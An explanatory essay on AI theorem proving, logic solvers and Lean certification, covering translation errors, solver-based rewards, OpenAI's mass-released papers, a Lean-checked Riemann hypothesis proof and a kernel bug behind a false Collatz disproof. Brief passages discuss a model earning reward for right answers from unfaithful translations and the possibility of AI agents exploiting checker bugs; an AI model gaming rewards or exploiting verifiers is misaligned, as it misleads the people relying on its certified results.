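The number of possible proofs grows just as quickly for a prover, though it doesn't have to add them all up. If it tries $b$ tactics at each goal and the proof needs $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible sequences. NanoProof, Kripner and Straka's small prover, samples six tactics at a time, which gives about 60 million sequences of ten steps. Each attempt in its final test had 512 search iterations, enough to cover all the sequences of four tactics and about a fifth of those with five if every iteration tried six tactics at one new goal. To find longer proofs, the prover depends on its network to pick promising tactics.

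NanoProof discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already met on the same path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one run. Removing 18% at every step would eliminate 86% of ten-step sequences. Splitting a goal can reduce the search far more. With six tactics to choose from at each step, two independent goals that take five steps each have 15,552 sequences between them, compared with about 60 million for a single goal that takes ten.

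Checking the steps usually takes little compute by comparison, although very large proofs are an exception. But some tools repeat much of the work. Lean REPL, a community project that lets other programs run tactics in Lean one at a time, rechecks the whole proof after each tactic, so a 50-step proof requires 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 step checks. Kripner and Straka's interface, which builds on Lean REPL, checks only the new step each time, which reduces the total to 50.

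NanoProof has one billion weights. Its final run took about 16 hours on four Nvidia A100s and 56 hours on four AMD MI250s, including the final test. Of the two earlier provers that it beat on MiniF2F, HyperTree Proof Search used roughly 90 times as much computing and ABEL roughly seven times as much. Kripner and Straka estimated these ratios from the hardware used. NanoProof's total leaves out the work of translating its 97,000 training problems into Lean, which other researchers had already done.

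Other open provers score much higher than NanoProof's 50.8%. BFS-Prover reached 73%, and its successor reached 82.4% with 7 billion weights and 86.1% with 32 billion. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of general language models. Kripner and Straka estimate that training BFS-Prover's base model took about 2,000 times as much computing as the whole NanoProof run.

That comparison is fair for the cost of building a prover from scratch. But a university that downloads Qwen2.5 doesn't pay for its training, so adapting an existing model may well be the better use of a small budget. Adding a still larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plan the proofs raised the successor's score to 95.1%.

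## Whether strong language models still gain from solvers and checkers

General language models can now do so much of what these systems do that a solver or checker is useful only if it adds something the model can't do as well alone. It could help find answers, supply rewards for training, or certify an answer the model already found. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that certifying has kept the most value. Solvers and checkers still help find answers when there are a huge number of combinations to search, but they matter much less for finding mathematical proofs than they did in 2024. Rewards from solvers can also train a model to translate problems into logic accurately, although OpenAI's IMO model learned to reason well without formal rewards.

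### From a question to a formula

The usual way to attach a solver to a language model is to have the model translate a question into logic and let the solver work out the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) follows these two steps with a third, in which a model or a set of fixed rules puts the answer back into ordinary words. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pipeline, in which the theorem prover Prover9 labels each conclusion true, false or uncertain. The model translates each question ten times, and *LINC* takes the most common label.

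Suppose the premises are "Only members may enter" and "Ana entered", and the question is whether Ana is a member. A correct translation of the premises is

```
all x. (Entered(x) -> Member(x))
Entered(Ana)
```

The prover assumes that Ana is not a member. The rule then implies that she didn't enter, which contradicts the second line. So Ana is a member.

The word "only" makes the rule easy to reverse:

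```
all x. (Member(x) -> Entered(x))
```

This means that every member entered, so Ana's entering no longer shows whether she is a member. The prover finds no contradiction in assuming either that she is a member or that she isn't, so the label is "uncertain". It gives no error message, because the reversed rule is a well-formed formula. With this rule, the prover can also prove false statements. Given that Ben is a member, it proves that he entered, even if he stayed at home.

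Even the correct translation omits the distinction between permission and behavior. "May enter" is about what people are allowed to do, but the formula is true only if they obeyed the rule. If nobody was guarding the door, Ana could have walked in without being a member. *Logic-LM* guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct, and the solver cannot check the translation.

### What a prover added to GPT-4

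Olausson and colleagues tested three language models on FOLIO, a set of logic questions that experts wrote in ordinary English. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it reasoned step by step in words, and when it only translated the questions into formal logic and left the reasoning to the prover.

| Model | Reasoning in words | Translating for the prover |
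|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 72.5 |

The prover added 14 points for the weakest model and 8 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with the prover, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The prover made a much bigger difference on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated questions in short, simple sentences. GPT-4 got 98.3% right with the prover, 26 points more than by reasoning in words. The sentences are easy to translate, but each question has about 19 premises on average, compared with five in FOLIO, and some proofs need five steps. GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect at every proof length with the prover, but without it did no better than chance once a proof needed two or more steps.

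Olausson and colleagues found that models gained nothing over answering directly when they wrote logical formulas and then worked out the answer themselves. Newer models may benefit more from logical notation. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) adds symbolic syntax to the model's reasoning, without a solver or extra training, and reports results competitive with those of a model trained on records of solvers working through problems.

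The two approaches also made different mistakes. On FOLIO, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when the prover returned "true" or "false", compared with 81% when it reasoned in words. But the prover gave fewer definite answers, because translations tend to lose information rather than add false information. In one example, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation omitted the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't derive that he gained knowledge. When GPT-4 reasoned in words, it sometimes reversed a rule, as in the example about members. From "students with an F1 visa must apply" and "Mike must apply", it concluded that Mike had an F1 visa.

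GPT-4 answered the 182 questions both by reasoning in words and by using the prover. It got 24 wrong only when reasoning in words, 29 wrong only with the prover, and 21 wrong both ways. Choosing the correct answer whenever either method found it would have scored 88%, well above either method alone. No one can choose that reliably, but disagreement between the two answers is a useful warning.

### Puzzles that need search and questions that need common sense

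*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) is the closest thing to a recent head-to-head test. It compares GPT-4o's reasoning in words with Prolog or Python code it wrote for a solver. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the better solver version for each task.

| Task | Reasoning in words | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, working backward from the answer | 90.3 | 87.8 |
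| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| Drawing conclusions from known facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |

In a Zebra puzzle, each house in a row has its own features, such as color, owner and pet, and the player uses a list of clues to work out which belongs where. With five houses and five features there are $(5!)^5$ arrangements, or about 25 billion, and with six of each there are about 140 million billion. A solver tries a value, follows its consequences and goes back if it hits a conflict. He and Wang observed that GPT-4o tended to apply one deduction after another instead of using trial and error, and often reasoned incorrectly on the hard puzzles. CodeLlama, a small model with 13 billion weights, solved 20% of them with a solver, more than twice as many as GPT-4o did without one.

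EntailmentBank problems, by contrast, require little search, but their conclusions depend on information the text leaves unstated, and GPT-4o's Prolog programs often left it out too. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem needs little implicit reasoning but has many possibilities to search.

Much of the gain on Zebra puzzles depended on showing GPT-4o an example of a good translation, in which each sentence of a puzzle became one line of code. The Python version solved 62.1% of the hard puzzles with the example and 26.5% without it. The choice of language also mattered, since Prolog reached 44.0% with the example. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) proposes choosing the language for each question.

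GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably overstate what the strongest models of late 2026 would gain. Those models reason at far greater length and can try out an assignment and abandon it, as a solver does. But the number of possible assignments grows so quickly with the size of the problem that reasoning in words must become impractical at some point, while solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) cites several 2025 benchmarks on which language models' accuracy fell significantly as the number of constraints grew.

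Using a solver also no longer requires a special pipeline. A coding agent can write the program itself when a puzzle needs one and reason in words otherwise. That should avoid most of the loss on tasks like EntailmentBank, if the agent can tell which problems need a solver.

### Where translation goes wrong

Supporters of solvers argue that translating a problem into logic is easier for a language model than reasoning through it. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) argues that this is because translation is a linguistic task, and predicts that models will keep improving faster at translation than at reasoning. Critics reply that a model must already understand "only members may enter" to translate it correctly. A model that understands a short question well enough to translate it can usually answer it too, which would explain why GPT-4 gained nothing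 from a solver on FOLIO.

Some translation errors are easy to catch. In the LINC experiments, 38% of StarCoder+'s translations contained syntax errors, compared with 13% of GPT-4's. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways. For example, "Summer" is a property in `Summer(July4)` but a thing in `Loves(Alex, Summer)`. A prover rejects such a formula, so the system can discard it and try again. In He and Wang's tests, when GPT-4o wrote Prolog without an example, allowing up to ten attempts instead of one raised its score on arithmetic with large numbers from 49% to 71%. With an example, the score rose only from 73% to 78%.

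Small models have trouble using a solver's error messages. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that understanding this feedback is a skill of larger models, and gives small models a separate verifier to help them correct such errors.

Reversed rules and missing facts are harder to catch, because the solver accepts them. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) tested translations by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 by passing them to solvers. Both models did well on datasets that follow clear logical templates, such as ProofWriter. They did much worse on FOLIO and AR-LSAT (puzzles from the US law school admission test), where translation errors were a major source of failures.

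A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows the same contrast in *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026). A program could run 99% of its first-pass translations for Logical Deduction, a set of 300 ordering puzzles, but the model did less well on AR-LSAT. Asking it to correct its own translations worked no better than having it generate several different ones. A translation that runs can still be wrong, for example because it reverses a rule.

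People also make mistakes when they translate sentences into logic. FOLIO's translations were written by experts, yet *Beyond Surface Forms* kept corrected versions for about 10% of the records. Olausson and colleagues had earlier discarded 22 of FOLIO's 204 test questions because of errors. When a dataset's own answers are wrong this often, a small difference in score between a model with a solver and one without is weak evidence that either is better.

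*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach* gives some idea of what a solver could add if translation into logic were perfect. Its system, ARGOS, has a language model suggest common-sense statements that are missing from the logic. With a small language model, ARGOS answered 81% of FOLIO questions correctly, compared with 71% when the same model reasoned in words 20 times and took the most common answer. The researchers used official translations where these existed and filtered out failed translations elsewhere, so a system that does its own translating would probably gain less.

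### Rewarding a faithful translation

A solver can also help during training by checking whether the model has translated a problem correctly. Sun and Meel trained language models to write programs for five solvers and related tools, and rewarded both the translation and the answer.

They use puzzles from SAT-Bench, each of which began as a logical formula. A language model turned the formula into a story with a yes-or-no question about whether all the conditions can hold together. Sun and Meel therefore have the correct translation of every puzzle. They write the reward as a sum of four parts:

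$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{equiv}}$$

- The model gets 0.1 for putting its answer in the required format.
- It gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing on a yes-or-no question therefore earns slightly less on average than admitting ignorance.
- It gets 0.1 if its last program runs without a compilation error and uses the solver it was told to use. The training chooses this solver at random, so that the model doesn't come to depend on one.
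- It gets 1 if its formula is logically equivalent to the original.

To test whether two formulas are equivalent, the solver Z3 searches for a case in which one is true and the other is false. If the original rule is "anyone who entered is a member" and the model has reversed it to "every member entered", Z3 could return a case in which Ana is a member who stayed out. The original rule is true in that case and the reversed one is false, so the formulas aren't equivalent.

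If the model reverses the rule but happens to give the right answer, its reward is 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, while a faithful translation gets 2.2. A reward for correct answers alone would be the same for both attempts. This is the same problem as a reasoning shortcut, but here the training can detect it because the symbols have names that match the story.

Sun and Meel report that the training substantially improved the models' use of solvers, both on the kinds of task used in training and on different puzzles from the Enigmata collection. However, the equivalence reward needs a reference formula for every problem. Puzzles that began as formulas already have one, but someone would have to write one for a contract or an insurance claim. So the method can teach models to translate more carefully in general, but it can't check the translations that matter most to users.

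### The Olympiad with and without Lean

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points. People had translated the problems for them, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours per session. Both solved five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google's model had earned 35 points, according to Dawn. About 10% of the human contestants won gold that year, and five had perfect scores.

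In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that they were the first AI developers to announce results that year. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process.

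These results show that a model can now find proofs at this level without Lean and without people translating the problems, but not that giving up Lean caused the improvement. The 2025 models were a year newer, the problems were different, and Harmonic's Aristotle, which does use Lean, also reached gold-medal level that year. A fair test would give the same model the same problems and the same amount of computing, with and without Lean.

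Outside contests, Lean is now used after the search for a proof instead of during it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten new results from an internal version of its Astra model. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the price OpenAI charged for a model already on sale.

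### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased general model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

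Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the math papers OpenAI released came with some Lean code, though in some cases the code doesn't cover the main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. For the rest, readers have only the written argument. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

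OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but the withdrawals are still weak evidence that checking helps, for several reasons.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), all three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the two others depended on. About 55% of the released papers had no Lean code, so that is the chance that an error in a randomly chosen paper would have been in one without it. Three independent errors would all have been in such papers about 17% of the time, which would be more informative, though still not conclusive.

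The papers with and without Lean code differed in other ways. OpenAI said that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them, so the results in the first batch were probably easier to formalize. One of the withdrawn papers is about Weil classes, a topic closely related to the Hodge conjecture. Lean's library still lacks the definitions needed even to state that conjecture, and a recent attempt to state it took more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The subject's difficulty could have both made an error more likely and kept the paper out of the first batch.

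Selection could also work in Lean's favor. If OpenAI tried to formalize a paper and failed because a step was wrong, the paper would have stayed in the group without Lean code or gone unpublished. The checking would then have helped without producing a certificate.

By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Knowing how many of those 14 had Lean code would be more informative than the three withdrawals. An even better test would be to choose papers at random, formalize half of them, and have specialists look for errors in all of them without knowing which ones had been formalized.

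The stronger argument for certifying is the reading it could save. If a specialist needed a week to check each paper, all 722 would take about 14 years. Leech and colleagues give the example of one 199-page paper, which proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis predicts, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. (The full hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.) The formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

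The work needed to produce such a certificate varies enormously. Epoch AI reports that the proof about Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet formalized. If someone adds that result to the library, later proofs can cite it, and certifying them should take much less work.

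Certificates are most valuable for results that other papers build on. Another paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof, just as a wrong sign in one paper invalidated two others, and OpenAI withdrew all three.

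## What a machine-checked result guarantees and whether people can understand it

A Lean certificate shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. It doesn't show that the statement is the one people care about or explain why it is true. The Riemann hypothesis is the best test so far of what a certificate is worth by itself, because at first the certificate was the only evidence available. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take nearly seven years at 100 pages a day.

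### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a proof. They appeared on Buzzard's blog, Xena. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the day after the proof, with an answer to each:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
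2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Mathlib's statement is short. For every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\;\; s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

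The Riemann hypothesis has always excluded the trivial zeros of the zeta function, which are the negative even numbers. The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. A number theorist can check these conditions in a few minutes.

Approving the statement does not ensure that the code proves it, because a library of this size could easily contain a second definition with a familiar name. If one of the files defined its own zeta function, a theorem called `RiemannHypothesis` might be about something else. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis, and the two tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem. This comparison lets people know what the 17 million lines prove without reading any of them.

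The list of axioms matters for a similar reason. Lean accepts the following two lines:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem done : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The first line assumes the Riemann hypothesis and the second "proves" it from that assumption. The kernel accepts the proof because the theorem does follow. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list would include `shortcut`. It also shows when a proof has a gap marked with `sorry`.

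Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an independent check of the proof on servers at the University of Waterloo. The library's five main theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof treat equivalent objects as one, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty collection. Most of modern mathematics relies on similar assumptions, so rejecting the proof because of its axioms would mean rejecting much other mathematics too.

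Rubinstein also ran nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. It checked the 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations that the five theorems depend on, and found no errors.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for Buzzard's question about the statement, because Mathlib already had a good one. Xena has an example of how a statement can go wrong, which in slightly different notation is

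```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 add up to a third raised to that power. But Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because you can write a statement in Lean without claiming it's true.

This statement has no valid proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the mistake. An error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to fix the definition by requiring the numbers to be positive, but types `x < 0` instead of `x > 0`. No natural number meets that condition, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

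According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement but not that the statement is the intended one. This also limits autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language by AI. The lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguish translating a statement from translating its proof. Lean rejects a badly translated proof, but it may certify the wrong theorem if the AI model translates the statement badly.

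Many statements are much harder to check than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of all the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks definitions of most of these groups. When Buzzard wrote about the test, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the 5,600 lines of definitions carefully.

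Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as a wrong definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no valid proof could exist. But if one entry on the list were so broad that it matched every group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Someone has to read the definitions to rule out that kind of mistake, which is feasible at 5,600 lines.

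Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. This was true of about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, in OpenAI's October release. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would have wrongly assumed that the code covered its main theorem.

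Learning to catch such mismatches doesn't take long. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that AI-written code had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. Taylor was "likely the *worst* student" in the course but already knew exactly what the theorems were supposed to mean, so checking a formalization of somebody else's paper would be harder.

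### The bug behind a false disproof

Even a perfect statement is no use if the kernel accepts an invalid proof, as happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda accepted it.

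Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug involved types that refer to themselves through another type. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached, so the definition of "tree" contains "list of trees". Lean's kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type to stand in for the list of trees. Some container types also take an extra parameter that none of their contents mention. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped such parameters without checking them.

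An attacker could put a meaningless term in that position and use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker could also have used the bug to make Lean accept a bogus proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Lean's front end, which turns source code into formal objects, would normally have caught the meaningless term, but Kumar's code bypassed the front end by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Someone suggested restricting programs that can do this, but de Moura calls the idea misguided. Attackers can also write Lean's compiled files themselves, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

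nanoda didn't have this bug, but the version that accepted the disproof had a different one. It failed to check the name of a type when a proof extracted one component of a larger object. Lean's kernel never looked at the meaningless term, and nanoda looked at it but wrongly accepted it. nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. The tool that compares statements was no protection either. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, warns that the bug could be exploited even with that tool.

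Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

### Many checkers or smaller ones

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the episode. Lean stores a complete proof object, which takes a lot of memory, partly so that other programs can recheck it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, independent checking failed too. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

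Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Isabelle constructs types like the tree from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. This is tedious work for the people who build the proof assistant, but they only have to do it once.

De Moura's post-mortem, two days later, gave an example of the kind Paulson was missing. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the model found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that had fooled anybody, but they show that a second checker can help. Paulson's point about size still holds. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three soundness problems found with AI testing, and Lean's developers are now trying to simplify the kernel's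 logic.

Independent checkers protect better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. A mistake that one checker misses is unlikely to get past another written by different people in a different language. But an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can exploit all the bugs in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. The manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for both. So far this is only a precaution. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

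Breitner's own answer was a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and its proof under his close supervision. The proof translates Lean's types into sets and the objects of each type into members of the corresponding set. If the checker accepts $e$ as an object of type $t$, then

$$[e] \in [t]$$

where the brackets stand for the translation. A proof of a statement is an object of that statement's type, and `False` translates to the empty set. The empty set has no members, so the checker can never accept a proof of `False`.

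This rules out bugs like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but some assumptions remain. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the argument assumes the set theory is consistent, and that Lean's official kernel checked the argument. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a mistake. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to trigger bugs in two unrelated compilers.

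Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did the official kernel and several programs by outsiders. Probably no long proof in mathematics has been checked more thoroughly. Unlike a human referee, these programs can't get tired or skip a step that looks routine.

### What formalizing and checking cost

Until recently, writing a formal proof took so much work that few people asked for one. Thomas Hales led the project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years to produce about 500,000 lines, or 25,000 lines per person per year.

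Hales also lists how quickly AI took over this work:

| Date | What AI formalized |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook, in two weeks |
| March 2026 | The best sphere packing in 24 dimensions |
| May 2026 | Much of 26 mathematics textbooks |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem |

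Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents, working together and largely on their own, finished a formal proof in 11 days. At the rate of the Kepler project, their 13 million lines would have taken 520 work-years. (The comparison flatters the AI, because its code is long-winded. After the March project, people cut about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.)

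Early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which. According to the accompanying *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for the run beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Before working on an intermediate statement, agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early.

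The agents produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. That is roughly 570 tokens for every line of code that isn't boilerplate. A line of Lean contains far fewer, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning and failed attempts.

The finished proof also shows how formal results can build on each other. Its main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but an earlier Lean proof had already covered the odd primes below 37, so the agents could cite it for the smaller ones. Lean automatically checks that the two arguments fit together exactly, which a mathematician would have to do by hand with ordinary papers.

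Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the result by compiling the code. He declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On that machine, he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It has about five times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line took nearly four times as long on average.

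Most of this work is running the tactics, which a separate checker doesn't have to repeat. For example, con-leche can check an export of all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current method for outside checkers won't scale much further. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and there are proposals for libraries of over a billion. Anyone can check a formal proof in principle, but checking the largest ones already requires a very powerful computer.

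### Certainty without understanding

After the Riemann proof had passed every check, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*). For some purposes that doesn't matter. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results require only that it be true. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalized hypothesis. The new proof makes that guarantee unconditional, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

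Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than this. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. Their main example is a project to formalize the optimal packing of spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. completed the formalization first, with AI-generated code. The original team tried to clean up this code but found it wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and wrote a replacement, still using plenty of AI.

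They have a similar view of the Fermat formalization, which they think mainly showed what AI can do. Number theorists had no serious doubts about the theorem, and Buzzard was 99.9% sure that the existing proof was fine. The code isn't in a form that Mathlib would accept, so it probably won't help much with later work.

The certificate matters much more when the result is new. Avigad and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it's correct. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a stronger example, because there was no written proof to referee. Around the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by people in ordinary mathematical language. According to Torres, readers using AI models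 reported problems with it within hours. A mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true should trust the machine-checked proof over Masullo's draft, even though only the draft is readable.

Hales would probably put more weight on this certainty than Avigad and colleagues do, since he most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining results and finding the right proof instead of the first one. The two views are compatible, because people have more time to work out why a result is true if machines can establish that it is.

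That work has started for the Riemann hypothesis. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a shorter version that proves all five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein compared the compact edition's statements with the originals and spent five hours checking its proofs with six kernels, and it passed. The theorem therefore didn't require most of the original's length, which came from how Claude and Alpöge had arrived at the proof.

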